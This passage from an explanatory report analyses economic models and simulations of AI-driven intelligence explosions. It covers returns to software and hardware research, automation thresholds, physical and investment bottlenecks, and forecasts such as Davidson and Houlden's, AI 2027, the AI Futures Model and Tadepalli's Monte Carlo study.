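- Hardware, fH rH: in the same way, the computing power that a dollar buys rises by fH rH percent.
- Other technology, fA rA/(1−α): better technology raises output by fA rA percent at first. People invest part of the extra output in buildings and machines, which raise output again, and these rounds multiply the original gain by 1/(1−α).
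- Production, fY: AI labour also makes goods and services directly. Labour's weight in production is 1−α, which cancels the multiplier from reinvestment, so output rises by fY percent.

If developers spend a constant share of the economy's output on chips, extra output buys proportionally more of them. AI labour is the product of spending, computing power per dollar and software, so their percentage gains add up. If 1% more AI labour leads to gains totalling more than 1%, growth accelerates.

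### How much automation the condition requires

The model uses returns of about 1 for software, based on the language-model data of Ho and colleagues, and returns of 5 for hardware and 0.32 for other technology, both from Bloom and colleagues. Labour's share of income is 0.6, so α is 0.4 and the last term's multiplier is 1.67.

If AI automates the same share f of tasks everywhere, the left side of the condition is

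f × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.32/0.6) = 7.53f

which passes 1 when f is 13.3%. The other thresholds follow in the same way.

| Where AI does the work | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|
| Software research only | 100% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Every sector | 13% |

Hardware research dominates this calculation. A hardware task counts five times as much as a software or production task, and about nine times as much as a task in other research. (*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, written by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues for the general public, gives the ratio of hardware to production as about ten, which does not match the formula.) Adding the entire rest of the economy to software and hardware lowers the threshold only from 17% to 13%.

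Fully automating production gives a total of exactly 1, even if no research is automated. Growth is then exponential, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, but it can be very fast. Trammell and Korinek find across a range of models that automating production alone would greatly raise the growth rate, and that workers' share of income would fall sharply.

Automation has modest effects until it nears the threshold. According to the column, automating 8% of tasks in every sector with AI would double the economy's long-run growth rate, and automating another 5% would make growth explosive. With 8% of tasks automated, the total is 0.6, so a 1% increase in AI labour leads to further increases of 0.6%, 0.36% and so on, for 2.5% overall. With 12% automated, the overall increase is about 10%. Someone watching growth rates as automation rose from zero to 8% would therefore have little warning of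 how much the next few percent could raise them.

The 20% threshold for hardware depends on the return of 5. With the range of measures in Bloom and colleagues, the threshold could be from 14% to 39%. If researchers' thinking makes up only 60% of the inputs to chip research, as Forethought assumes, r falls to 3, which raises the threshold to 33% for hardware alone and 18% for all sectors. If future chip research had returns of only 1, hardware would need full automation, as software does, and the threshold for all sectors would be 28%.

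### The six-year simulation

The condition does not determine how soon an economy reaches infinity, and the paper acknowledges that one just above the threshold may take many decades. The paper estimates the timing with a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. In the simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, and the equations reach infinity within six years.

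In that scenario the total is 1.33, with software contributing 1, hardware 0.25, production 0.05 and other technology about 0.03. Software alone would be exactly at the threshold of 1, so even a little automation elsewhere pushes the total above it. Chip research accounts for three-quarters of the excess.

The simulation assumes investment rates that its authors call unrealistic. This affects the date more than the direction. If spending on compute is a constant share of output, the size of that share cancels out of the condition. It still determines how quickly the stock of chips grows, and so how soon the physical loops contribute anything.

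The software term also takes little account of experimental compute. In Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, software returns are 0.95 if research effort includes compute, with two-thirds of the weight on compute and only one-third on AI labour. The physical loops partly make up for this, because they supply more compute for experiments as well as for running AI researchers. In the simulated scenario they make physical compute grow about a third as fast as AI labour. The software term becomes 0.95 × (0.33 + 0.67 × 0.33), or 0.52, and the total falls from 1.33 to 0.85. On those figures there is no explosion in six years or later, unless better software also reduces the compute that experiments need.

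Finally, the simulation does not account for the possibility that the tasks people still do will slow down the rest, even though people do 95% of the work outside software research.

### Automation against bottlenecks

The low thresholds rely on an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. With that elasticity, if AI does 13% of a sector's tasks and AI labour grows a millionfold, the sector's labour input rises about sixfold, and it has no upper limit. With an elasticity of 0.5, the task model of Aghion and colleagues limits the increase to a factor of 1/0.87², or about 1.32, even with unlimited AI labour.

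Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks of this kind are important. They call the effect endogenous dampening, because the terms in the condition shrink as the AI workforce grows. But they argue that f doesn't have to stay constant. If AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough, the bottleneck recedes as fast as the AI workforce grows, and growth can still be explosive.

The task model gives an idea of how quickly that would have to happen. For research effort to keep doubling when AI labour is abundant, the share of tasks that only people can do must shrink by a factor of 2^(1−σ) with every doubling. At σ = 0.5, that is a fall of 29%. If software returns are 1, research effort has to double as often as software does. Software that triples every year then requires the human share to fall by about 42% a year. If the doubling time shortened to three months, the share would have to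 fall by 75% a year, so automation has to speed up as the economy does. Tadepalli's rough estimate of a 60% fall for each doubling of cumulative research would be enough.

The history of chips suggests that this feedback does not easily produce explosive growth. Chan and colleagues point out that better chips have powered better chip-design tools for decades. Yet this loop hasn't made chip density grow any faster. If software tools had taken over a fifth of chip research in the model's sense, growth should have exploded. Either the tools replaced less human work than that, or engineers' remaining tasks, including new ones that the tools created, absorbed the gain. AI that can learn almost any task could take over those remaining tasks too, but the past doesn't show how fast it would do so.

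### Energy, land and physical limits

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to the idea that AI could raise world output growth to 30% a year, and estimated how likely each was to block such growth even if AI could do most or all tasks.

| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | 10–33% |
| The hardest tasks take decades to automate | 10–33% |
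| AI is too unreliable or unsafe to use widely | 10–33% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% |
| New technology is harder to find than estimated | 1–10% |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | 1–10% |
| Earlier inventions didn't speed up growth | 1–10% |
| The economy hits fundamental physical limits | 1–10% |

If the objections were independent, these ranges would leave a 9% to 57% chance that none of them succeeds. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that they are correlated, because very capable AI could find ways around several obstacles at once. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if such AI arrives, and that a probability below 20% would be unreasonably low.

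Their argument about scarce inputs starts from a condition for explosive growth in the whole economy, r + d > 1. Here r is the return to research on technology in general, and d is the percentage by which output rises when all the inputs that investment can expand rise by 1%. Since r is about 0.32, growth explodes if d is above 0.68. Land, energy and other inputs that investment can't expand would prevent this only if they had almost a third of the weight in production. They doubt that the weight is that large today, but the weight of a scarce input can rise as other inputs become abundant, for the same reason that human tasks become the bottleneck in research.

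They compare the sunlight that reaches the Earth with the energy people use and find that energy use could grow about a thousandfold. Cities and other built-up land cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so the built-up area could grow a bit less than a hundredfold. An economy growing 30% a year takes almost 18 years to grow a hundredfold, so these limits would allow many years of explosive growth even without gains in efficiency.

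The comparison shows how much energy the planet could eventually supply, but not how quickly people or robots could build the power plants, grid connections and chip factories. Construction speed would limit a loop that doubles in months long before sunlight ran short. As evidence on speed, Erdil and Besiroglu cite China, whose economy grew by around 10% a year for a long period and by 15% in its best years. Explosive growth would need about twice that peak rate, which they think is plausible with AI helping to build. A chip industry that had to double every few months would need to grow far faster than that.

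They also considered long-run economic history. World economic growth has sped up about 30-fold since the agricultural era and has met one major new bottleneck, slowing population growth. If that frequency is typical, there is a 40% chance of meeting another before growth becomes ten times faster. They lowered this to the range in the table because the condition on d looks easy to meet.

Erdil and Besiroglu's figure may understate the obstacle from regulation, since governments can easily find large data centres and chip factories. They agree that this makes AI easier to restrict at first, but argue that cheaper hardware and better algorithms would steadily reduce the compute a developer needs, and that the economic and military rewards would tempt governments to defect. They give the example of Britain, which tried to keep its industrial machinery to itself from the 1780s to the 1840s. Smugglers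 still took machines, blueprints and skilled workers abroad, and Parliament eventually lifted the ban.

### Paying for the compute

The stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to the Epoch AI figures that Davidson and colleagues cite in their column. That is 3.3-fold growth a year. If hardware prices still halve every 2.5 years, cheaper computing accounts for about a quarter of those doublings, and spending must have grown around 2.5-fold a year to produce the rest.

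Spending can't outgrow the economy at that pace for long. If it started at 1% of world output and grew 2.5-fold a year while the economy grew at its normal rate, it would reach 100% in about five years. Investors would reach the limit of what they were willing to commit long before then.

The reply is that AI would enlarge the economy that pays for it. This feedback is the economic half of the network model and works in principle at any scale. But for compute to keep growing at its recent rate without taking an ever larger share of output, the economy would also have to grow 2.5-fold a year, far faster than the 30% that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive. Compute growth is therefore likely to slow before the investment loop can support it, unless software or chip design has already begun to accelerate. Such a slowdown would delay an explosion but wouldn't change whether the condition for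 one is met, which depends on how strongly the loops respond and not on how fast compute is growing.

Individual companies face a tighter limit than the world does, because they have to earn back what they spend or persuade investors that they will. Nobody has yet measured how strongly better AI raises a developer's revenue, or how much of that revenue returns as useful research compute. Cunningham and colleagues' list of future work includes estimating their acceleration condition with economic feedback and extending their model to hardware and data.

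## Simulations of how fast and how far progress would go

A condition such as r > 1 shows whether progress would accelerate, but not when, how quickly or for how long. To estimate these, forecasters give every input a value and solve the equations one time step at a time. Most repeat this many times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges they consider plausible, and count how often each result occurs.

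Ord describes an early model from 1985 by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. The model assumes that computing speed first doubles in two years and that AI does the research behind each doubling. Every doubling makes the AI researchers twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. The model leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, the time it takes to make new chips and the physical limits on their speed. Later models differ mainly in which complications of this kind they include.

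### Compute-centric models

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra used the human brain as a guide to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system and when developers could afford it. Tom Davidson's compute-centric framework (2023) added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. In his model, investment, better chips and better software all raise effective compute. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the tasks in software and hardware research, from 20% at one threshold to 100% at another. The extra research then makes effective compute grow faster.

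Davidson defined takeoff as the time between the two thresholds, and his median estimate was about three years. The length depends on how far apart the thresholds are. If the upper threshold is 10,000 times the lower and effective compute grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts four years, or two if AI doubles the average pace. A 100-fold gap would halve both times.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the framework, with Davidson's settings, predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost everything people can, in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives a median of 2043, ten years earlier than the brain-based forecast without feedback. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected. With updated figures for both, the same equations give a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s, so these updates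 moved the date about as much as adding feedback did.

GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, puts similar equations inside a model of the whole economy. AI automates tasks in both production and research, which raises output. People divide the extra output between consumption and investment, including investment in chips. Spending on compute therefore depends on how much people expect to earn from AI, whereas many other models set it in advance. With its median parameters, GATE predicts AGI in 2034.

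AI Futures Project points out that neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims to do a good job of modeling the period after AI research is fully automated, which is when a software intelligence explosion would happen.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins when AI takes over all the research at one company. It assumes that compute stays fixed from then on and that nobody pauses for safety checks. Each step doubles the software level, then multiplies the last doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)) to get the next one, where p is the percentage by which 1% more research labour speeds up progress with compute fixed.

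| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to software, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of extra labour on the pace, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

They treat every distance to the limits within the range as equally likely, and spread the other three inputs evenly on a logarithmic scale.

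The initial speed-up is the jump in the pace of software progress when AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. In Davidson and Houlden's equations, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress only 2.8 times faster, because compute is fixed and the researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Faster thinking causes no duplication, so it has a larger effect, speeding up progress by a further factor of 5.5 for a total of 15. In interviews, five AI researchers' direct guesses implied a total speed-up of 10, while their separate estimates of its sources implied 28. A calculation based on how much researchers thought losing compute would slow them down gave 21. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements by the time AI replaces human researchers.

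The simulation produces these probabilities:

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to growing compute and the other half to better software. In their simulations compute stops growing, so software must provide all the progress, and achieving three years of AI progress in one year takes six years' worth of software progress.

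The one-year results are almost the same as if progress sped up once and then held a constant pace. At a constant pace, making three years of progress in one year would require a sixfold speed-up, and the assumed range gives a 60% chance of a speed-up at least that large. Ten years of progress would require a twentyfold speed-up, which has a 17% chance. With every input at its median, the pace never rises more than about a third above its starting level, and the first year brings about four years of progress, the same as without further acceleration.

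Acceleration matters much more over shorter periods. If the pace stayed constant, the chance of three years' progress within four months would fall from 41% to 21%, and ten years' progress would be impossible.

In a variant where AI's contribution builds up over five years, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%, and the chance of three years' progress is 59%. Davidson and Houlden think the difference comes from the higher r and more distant limits they assume in this variant, which starts earlier.

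At recent rates, effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so six years of progress is a millionfold increase. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that this could provide 1,000 times as many automated researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. A company that started with 30,000 automated researchers would then have 30 million.

### The limits of software

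The least certain input is how far software could improve. Davidson and Houlden start their estimate from human learning. A person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10^24 operations, and they assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28. Matching human efficiency would therefore require about four tenfold improvements, which they widen to a range of two to six.

Human learning could also be more efficient. People spend much of their time on things unrelated to their work, and their lessons could be better. They also have to communicate through language, while AI systems might share what they know directly. Together, these gains give 4 to 14 further tenfold improvements. Davidson and Houlden lower the top of this range to 10, in case some gains overlap, so the total is 6 to 16. They acknowledge that even the low end is far beyond any improvement in training efficiency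 that Epoch AI had measured.

The largest item on the list comes from the Chinchilla study. The brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, if it takes in one a second. The Chinchilla results suggest using about 20 pieces of data for each parameter. If the same rule applied to brains, a much smaller network trained on more data could perform as well as the brain with 10,000 to 100,000 times less compute.

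In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman doubts this estimate, which implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. The Chinchilla rule comes from language models, and Davidson and Houlden accept that brains might follow a very different rule. Leaving this gain out would change their total only from 6–16 to 5–15 tenfold improvements, because they had already cut four from the top of the range. If they made a similar cut for overlap among the remaining gains, the top would fall further.

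The results also depend on how r changes as software approaches its limits. In the model, r falls steadily to zero as software improves, and a loop that starts with a higher r uses up its remaining improvements sooner. Davidson and Houlden say the assumption of a steady fall could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns could collapse much earlier if further gains needed huge experiments, or they could hold up until software was within a factor of ten of its limits.

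Ord argues that progress would probably reach a speed limit before software reached its ceiling. The limit would come from the generation time, which is how long one round of the feedback loop takes. Suppose each round makes AI 50% better, the first round takes a year, and each later round takes 30% less time than the one before. Infinitely many rounds would then fit into 40 months. But if no round can take less than a month, the acceleration ends after about 37 months. AI then improves by 50% a month, or about 130-fold a year, until it approaches a ceiling.

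An explosion of this kind has three phases: growth that speeds up, very fast exponential growth, and a slowdown. Davidson and Houlden's main simulation has no minimum generation time, so it leaves out the middle phase. Ord adds that the level at which an explosion ends might depend on where it starts, since the best possible neural network could be far worse than the best possible AI on the same chips.

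### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

*AI 2027* depicts AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project published the scenario in April 2025, and its takeoff forecast divides the path into milestones, such as a superhuman coder and a superhuman AI researcher. For each gap between milestones, the forecasters estimated how long people would need without AI and how much AI would speed them up. If people would need ten years and AI makes them ten times faster, the gap takes one year.

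The forecast holds compute fixed. It uses an r of 2.77 in one place and 1.56 in another, so each doubling of research speed takes 64% or 78% as long as the one before, respectively. Davidson and Houlden's simulation gives roughly a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the scenario's median.

The project released a new model in December 2025, the AI Futures Model, which moved the arrival of a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031 with median settings. AI Futures Project attributes the five-year difference to four changes:

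| Change from the old model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| New estimates for the growth of time horizons and other inputs | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experimental compute becomes an input | 1 year |

The largest change partly corrects a mistake in the old timelines model, which assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely. In the Jones equation, this amounts to setting β to zero, which means ideas never get harder to find.

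In the new model, AI automates coding first and then research taste (skill at choosing experiments). The forecasters choose how compute and human staff change over time. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the median settings imply an elasticity of substitution of about 0.33 between coding tasks and 0.87 between labour and experimental compute. Research taste therefore matters most once AI does all the coding.

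With median settings, doubling effective compute improves research taste enough to make each experiment about 19% more valuable. But new ideas become harder to find, so keeping software growing at the same rate takes 24% more research effort. Better taste alone therefore can't keep progress accelerating, and each doubling of research speed takes about 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, however, taste improves quickly enough to sustain an acceleration.

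Growing compute can still produce a fast takeoff in the other simulations. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, the December version gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of fully automated coding and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip research, chip production and the wider economy.

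### Criticisms and revisions

The December model used METR's time horizons to predict when AI would automate coding. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that many of the tasks behind these measurements are unrealistic and that the human times come from a small, biased sample. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI completes in real work are much shorter than the benchmark suggests.

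The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and Thomas Kwa warns in a METR note that a model this complex can fit past data too closely and be hard to understand. He also points out that a single parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, can move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

His alternative model has eight parameters. AI's share of research tasks approaches 100% but never reaches it, and more work on one task can't make up for too little on another. With parameters at the middle of their assumed ranges, software progress is only about 2.6 times faster when AI does 99% of the tasks than without automation, because labour has a much smaller weight than compute. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032, and most simulations still produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. Growing compute contributes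 more to that increase than automated labour does.

Kwa's results are most sensitive to β and to how quickly automation increases with effective compute. Raising β to 0.9 delays the median only to 2034. He takes the similar dates from the two models as a sign that the larger model's conclusions also hold in a simpler one. But his inputs are educated guesses based partly on other forecasting models, so the agreement isn't independent evidence.

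The AI Futures Project accepted much of the criticism of time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to predict when coding will be automated. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other, which they prefer, extrapolates how much AI speeds up the companies' programmers.

In a simple version of the second method, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated in August 2026 that AI made programmers twice as fast, a gain of 100%. He assumed that this gain would double every five months and that a 20-fold speed-up would correspond to full automation. That takes 4.2 doublings, which puts full automation in May 2028. If the gain doubled every three and a half months, the date would be November 2027. If it doubled every five months but programmers were only 1.2 times as fast in August 2026, the date would be May 2029.

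With Kokotajlo's settings, all three methods gave similar dates, which he found encouraging. But he chose the settings for each method himself, and the authors admit they may have been unconsciously biased towards values that fitted their existing views.

The August version also simulates the training runs needed to put software improvements into use. This makes takeoff somewhat slower, in line with Ord's point about generation times. The authors' forecasts for automated coding, which assume that developers go as fast as they can, still differed widely:

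| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The time remaining until the median date therefore fell by about two years in less than eight months. Over the same period, the project found that its original scenario had been too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, measured progress at about 65% of the predicted pace and later raised the figure to 75%.

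In November 2026, new evidence suggested that the model had underestimated the speed of progress. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the probability of this had been below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. They listed possible explanations for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

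They kept only the simulations that matched the new figure, rather than rebuilding the model. In the median simulation, a superhuman AI researcher arrives in February 2027. The date is later if the simulations must also match an estimated 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, because that estimate implies slower growth since then. All these simulations were unlikely under the original model, so whatever made its forecast wrong could affect these dates too.

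Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The blogger thezvi puts the chance somewhat below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The forecasts rely heavily on METR's estimate, and outsiders can't check its most important evidence because Anthropic redacted it, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports.

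### What each model holds fixed

Some of the disagreement between simulations comes from what they leave out or set in advance.

| Model | Fixed, set in advance or left out | Changes within the model |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-centric framework (2023) | Effective compute needed for 20% and 100% automation | Investment, hardware, software, share of tasks automated |
| AI 2027 takeoff forecast (2025) | Compute, list of milestones, human-only time for each gap | Speed of research |
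| GATE (2025) | Effective compute needed for automation | Investment, output of the economy, hardware, software, share of tasks automated |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Compute, full automation of research, distance to the limits of software | Software, size of the AI workforce, r |
| AI Futures Model (2025–2026) | Paths of compute and human staff; no automated chip research or wider economy | Coding automation, research taste, software |
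| METR's simpler model (2026) | Paths of compute and human staff; no full automation or separate research taste | Share of tasks automated, software |

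## How the results change with the assumed parameters

Two forecasters who use the same equation can get very different dates from slightly different inputs. The value of r, the returns to software, matters most when it is close to 1, as many published estimates are.

The table shows when the Jones equation reaches infinity if AI does all the research, experimental compute is never a bottleneck and software initially triples every year. Many combinations of λ and β give the same r, so one column lists the dates with β fixed at 1 and the other lists them with λ fixed at 0.6.

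| r | What the estimate describes | Years to infinity, β = 1 | Years to infinity, λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | Chess engines | never | never |
| 1.07 | Efficiency of running AI | 13 | 23 |
| 1.2 | AI software, adjusted for fixed compute | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| 1.26 | Computer vision | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| 1.89 | Language models | 1.0 | 3.2 |

With β at 1, raising r from 1.07 to 1.2 brings the infinity forward by more than eight years, while raising r by the same amount, from 1.76 to 1.89, brings it forward by about two months.

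The estimates are much less precise than these steps. The 90% interval for Ho and Whitfill's language-model estimate is 1.07 to 3.21. If β is 1, the infinity is 13 years away at the low end of that interval and 5 months away at the high end. Their interval for computer vision is 0.73 to 2.09, so the infinity never happens at the low end and is 10 months away at the high end.

If λ is 0.6, the infinity is at least 18 months away, however high r is. In the example by Chan and colleagues, λ is 1.40, β is 1.01 and progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months. Lowering λ to its usual ceiling of 1 without changing β would put r just below 1, and progress would never accelerate. Lowering β as well, to keep r the same, would only delay the tenfold speed-up to about 23 months.

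### Returns and substitution together

If experiments need compute, the outcome also depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experimental compute. The next table gives the pace of progress after software has improved 1,000-fold, as a multiple of the starting pace. The table assumes that compute is fixed, β is 1, and researchers and compute start with equal weights. The last column treats research effort as proportional to the number of researchers, which is eventually true if σ is above 1.

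| r | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1 | σ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| 1.07 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 1.6 |
| 1.26 | 0.007 | 0.08 | 6.0 |
| 1.89 | 0.017 | 0.68 | 470 |

When σ is 1 and the weights are equal, r has to exceed 2, so all four values are too low. The highest, 1.89, would be enough if researchers had a weight of 53% instead of 50%. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of one third for researchers, r would have to exceed 3. When σ is 0.7 and β is positive, no value of r is high enough in the long run.

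This grid varies r and σ independently, but the correct estimate of r depends on σ. Compute at leading companies has grown faster than staff. If the two are poor substitutes, staff, the scarcer input, determined how fast research effort grew, and dividing software growth by staff growth gives roughly the right r. If they are good substitutes, research effort grew mostly because of compute, and the same calculation overestimates r. The estimate of r therefore needs the largest reduction at the values of σ that make an explosion easiest.

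Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI show the size of this effect. The columns for low and high σ show limiting cases, in which one input determines the growth of research effort.

| | σ far below 1 | σ = 1 | σ far above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings of research effort per year | 1.23 | 1.66 | 1.88 |
| r if software improves 3-fold a year | 1.29 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| r if software improves 10-fold a year | 2.71 | 2.00 | 1.76 |
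| r needed for lasting acceleration on fixed compute | no value is enough | 3 | 1 |

At threefold progress, OpenAI's figures fail the condition at every σ. At tenfold progress they pass only if researchers are good substitutes for compute.

### Tadepalli's simulation

A Monte Carlo simulation draws all the parameters at random many times, instead of trying a few values for each. Tadepalli does this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drawing six inputs 200,000 times. In his model, an intelligence explosion requires both efficiency returns and capability returns to exceed 1. Both conditions hold in 49% of draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%.

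He then calculates what share of the variance in the outcome (explosion or no explosion) would disappear on average if researchers knew one input exactly. The growth rates in the table are continuous yearly rates.

| Input | Range | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the efficiency of AI | 0.42–2.02 | 45% |
| Growth in research inputs | 0.64–1.15 | 11% |
| Tail index k, which sets how rare long tasks are | 0.52–1.87 | 2% |
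| σ between research tasks | 0–0.83 | 2% |
| Software's share of time-horizon growth | 0.31–0.71 | 1% |
| Growth in time horizons | 1.57–2.36 | 0% |

None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth lead to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The shares add up to only 61% because much of the outcome depends on combinations of parameters. For example, a middling rate of efficiency growth leads to an explosion if research inputs grew slowly, but not if they grew quickly.

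σ accounts for just 2% of the variance here, yet it decides the outcome in Whitfill and Wu's conditions. The two papers use the letter for different things: Whitfill and Wu's σ is between researchers and experimental compute, and Tadepalli's is between research tasks.

Tadepalli's σ affects only the capability condition, which usually holds anyway. With the other inputs at their central values, capability returns rise from 1.35 when σ is zero to about 8 when it is 0.83. His range for σ ends below 1, the value at which Whitfill and Wu's condition changes. Values above 1 would make the capability condition hold automatically, but the share of draws that produce an explosion could rise only to 56%, because the efficiency condition would still fail in the other 44%.

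The model leaves out experimental compute, so experimental compute can't account for any of the variance in the model's results, however important it is in reality. The 45% attributed to efficiency growth is a share of the uncertainty within this model.

### Why 49% of draws is not a 49% chance

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. He chose the input distributions to cover the published evidence, which is noisy and describes past AI development. Some of the inputs also cover different periods. He measures research staff growth mostly since late 2022, but the main estimate of efficiency growth covers April 2024 to November 2025.

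The result also depends on how he combines his sources. His average for efficiency growth gives half the weight to a rate of 1.17 a year and the rest to rates of 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09. The lowest rate counts only gains that do not depend on the scale of training. Using a geometric mean with the same weights would lower the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.83 and the share of draws that meet the efficiency condition from 56% to about 34%. Leaving out the lowest rate would raise the returns to 1.26 and the share to about 70%.

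He bases the spread on the sources' error margins, not on how much their estimates differ. A rate as low as 0.09 therefore almost never occurs in the simulation, although the source of that estimate has a sixth of the weight.

When the central estimate is this close to the threshold, almost any symmetrical distribution puts about half of the draws on each side. Its width matters more for the extremes. Davidson and Houlden get their range for r by dividing and multiplying a median of 1.2 by three. The next table uses other factors.

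| Factor | Range of r | Share above 1 | Share above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6–2.4 | 63% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.4–3.6 | 58% | 27% |
| 10 | 0.12–12 | 54% | 39% |

A forecaster who is less sure about r should therefore be slightly less confident that progress will accelerate, but should assign a much higher probability to very strong acceleration.

The range assumed for a parameter can also rule out some outcomes in advance. Davidson and Houlden assume that software can improve by only 6 to 16 years' worth of AI progress at the recent pace before it reaches its limits. Ten years' worth of progress is therefore impossible in 40% of their simulations, however strong the feedback is. In a discussion of the work, one of them agreed that the real uncertainty about these limits is much wider than their range, and that a wider range would give more weight to dramatic explosions.

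Tadepalli draws his inputs independently because they come from unrelated sources, but the quantities may be related. Better algorithms probably make AI more efficient and also let it do longer tasks, so the two conditions may tend to hold together. If 56% of draws meet the efficiency condition and 85% meet the capability condition, the share that meets both could be from 41% to 56%, depending on how the conditions are related.

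### Uncertainty about the equation

Drawing parameters at random shows how an equation's results vary with its inputs, but not whether the equation is right. For σ, there is more uncertainty about whether the equation is right than about which value to use.

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58 with their equation for raw compute and at −0.10 with their equation for near-frontier experiments. Changing the data affects the estimates much less than changing the equation. They are 2.64 and −0.13 without the 2024 observations, and 2.30 and −0.01 with only DeepMind, which has the best wage data. A forecaster who drew σ from the error margin around one equation's estimate would almost never get a value near the other's.

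The near-frontier equation explains 98% of the variation in the data, compared with 86% for the other equation. This better fit is weak evidence in its favour, because Whitfill and Wu calculated research compute as a fixed share of training compute and then used training compute to explain research compute.

The estimated probability of an explosion depends on how likely a forecaster considers each equation. Suppose someone considers Whitfill and Wu's two equations equally likely, believes that the near-frontier one rules out an explosion, and accepts Tadepalli's 49% probability of an explosion if the other is right. The overall probability is then about 25%. If better software also reduces the compute needed for near-frontier experiments, the near-frontier equation no longer rules out an explosion and the overall probability rises.

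Nobody knows the formula that combines people, AI and experiments into research progress, but the condition proposed by Cunningham and colleagues needs only the percentage by which better AI raises research effort today. Companies might be able to measure that directly. The measurement would apply only to the present, and what happens as AI improves would still depend on the formula.

Ord shows that measuring returns over one stretch of AI progress establishes little about whether growth reaches infinity, because that depends on the whole relationship between the level of AI and its rate of improvement. Stronger returns later can make up for weak ones, and strong returns can disappear. Ord still counts strong returns today as some evidence for an explosion.

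### Parameters that drift

All the dates in the first table are based on a constant r, although r must eventually fall as software nears its limits. Even a slow decline changes the dates substantially.

The table gives the peak pace of progress, as a multiple of the starting pace, when β is 1 and r falls by a fixed amount with each doubling of software. Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions imply a fall of about 0.03 per doubling.

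| Initial r | r falls by 0.03 per doubling | By 0.05 | By 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| 1.26 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.89 | 9,400 | 240 | 16 |

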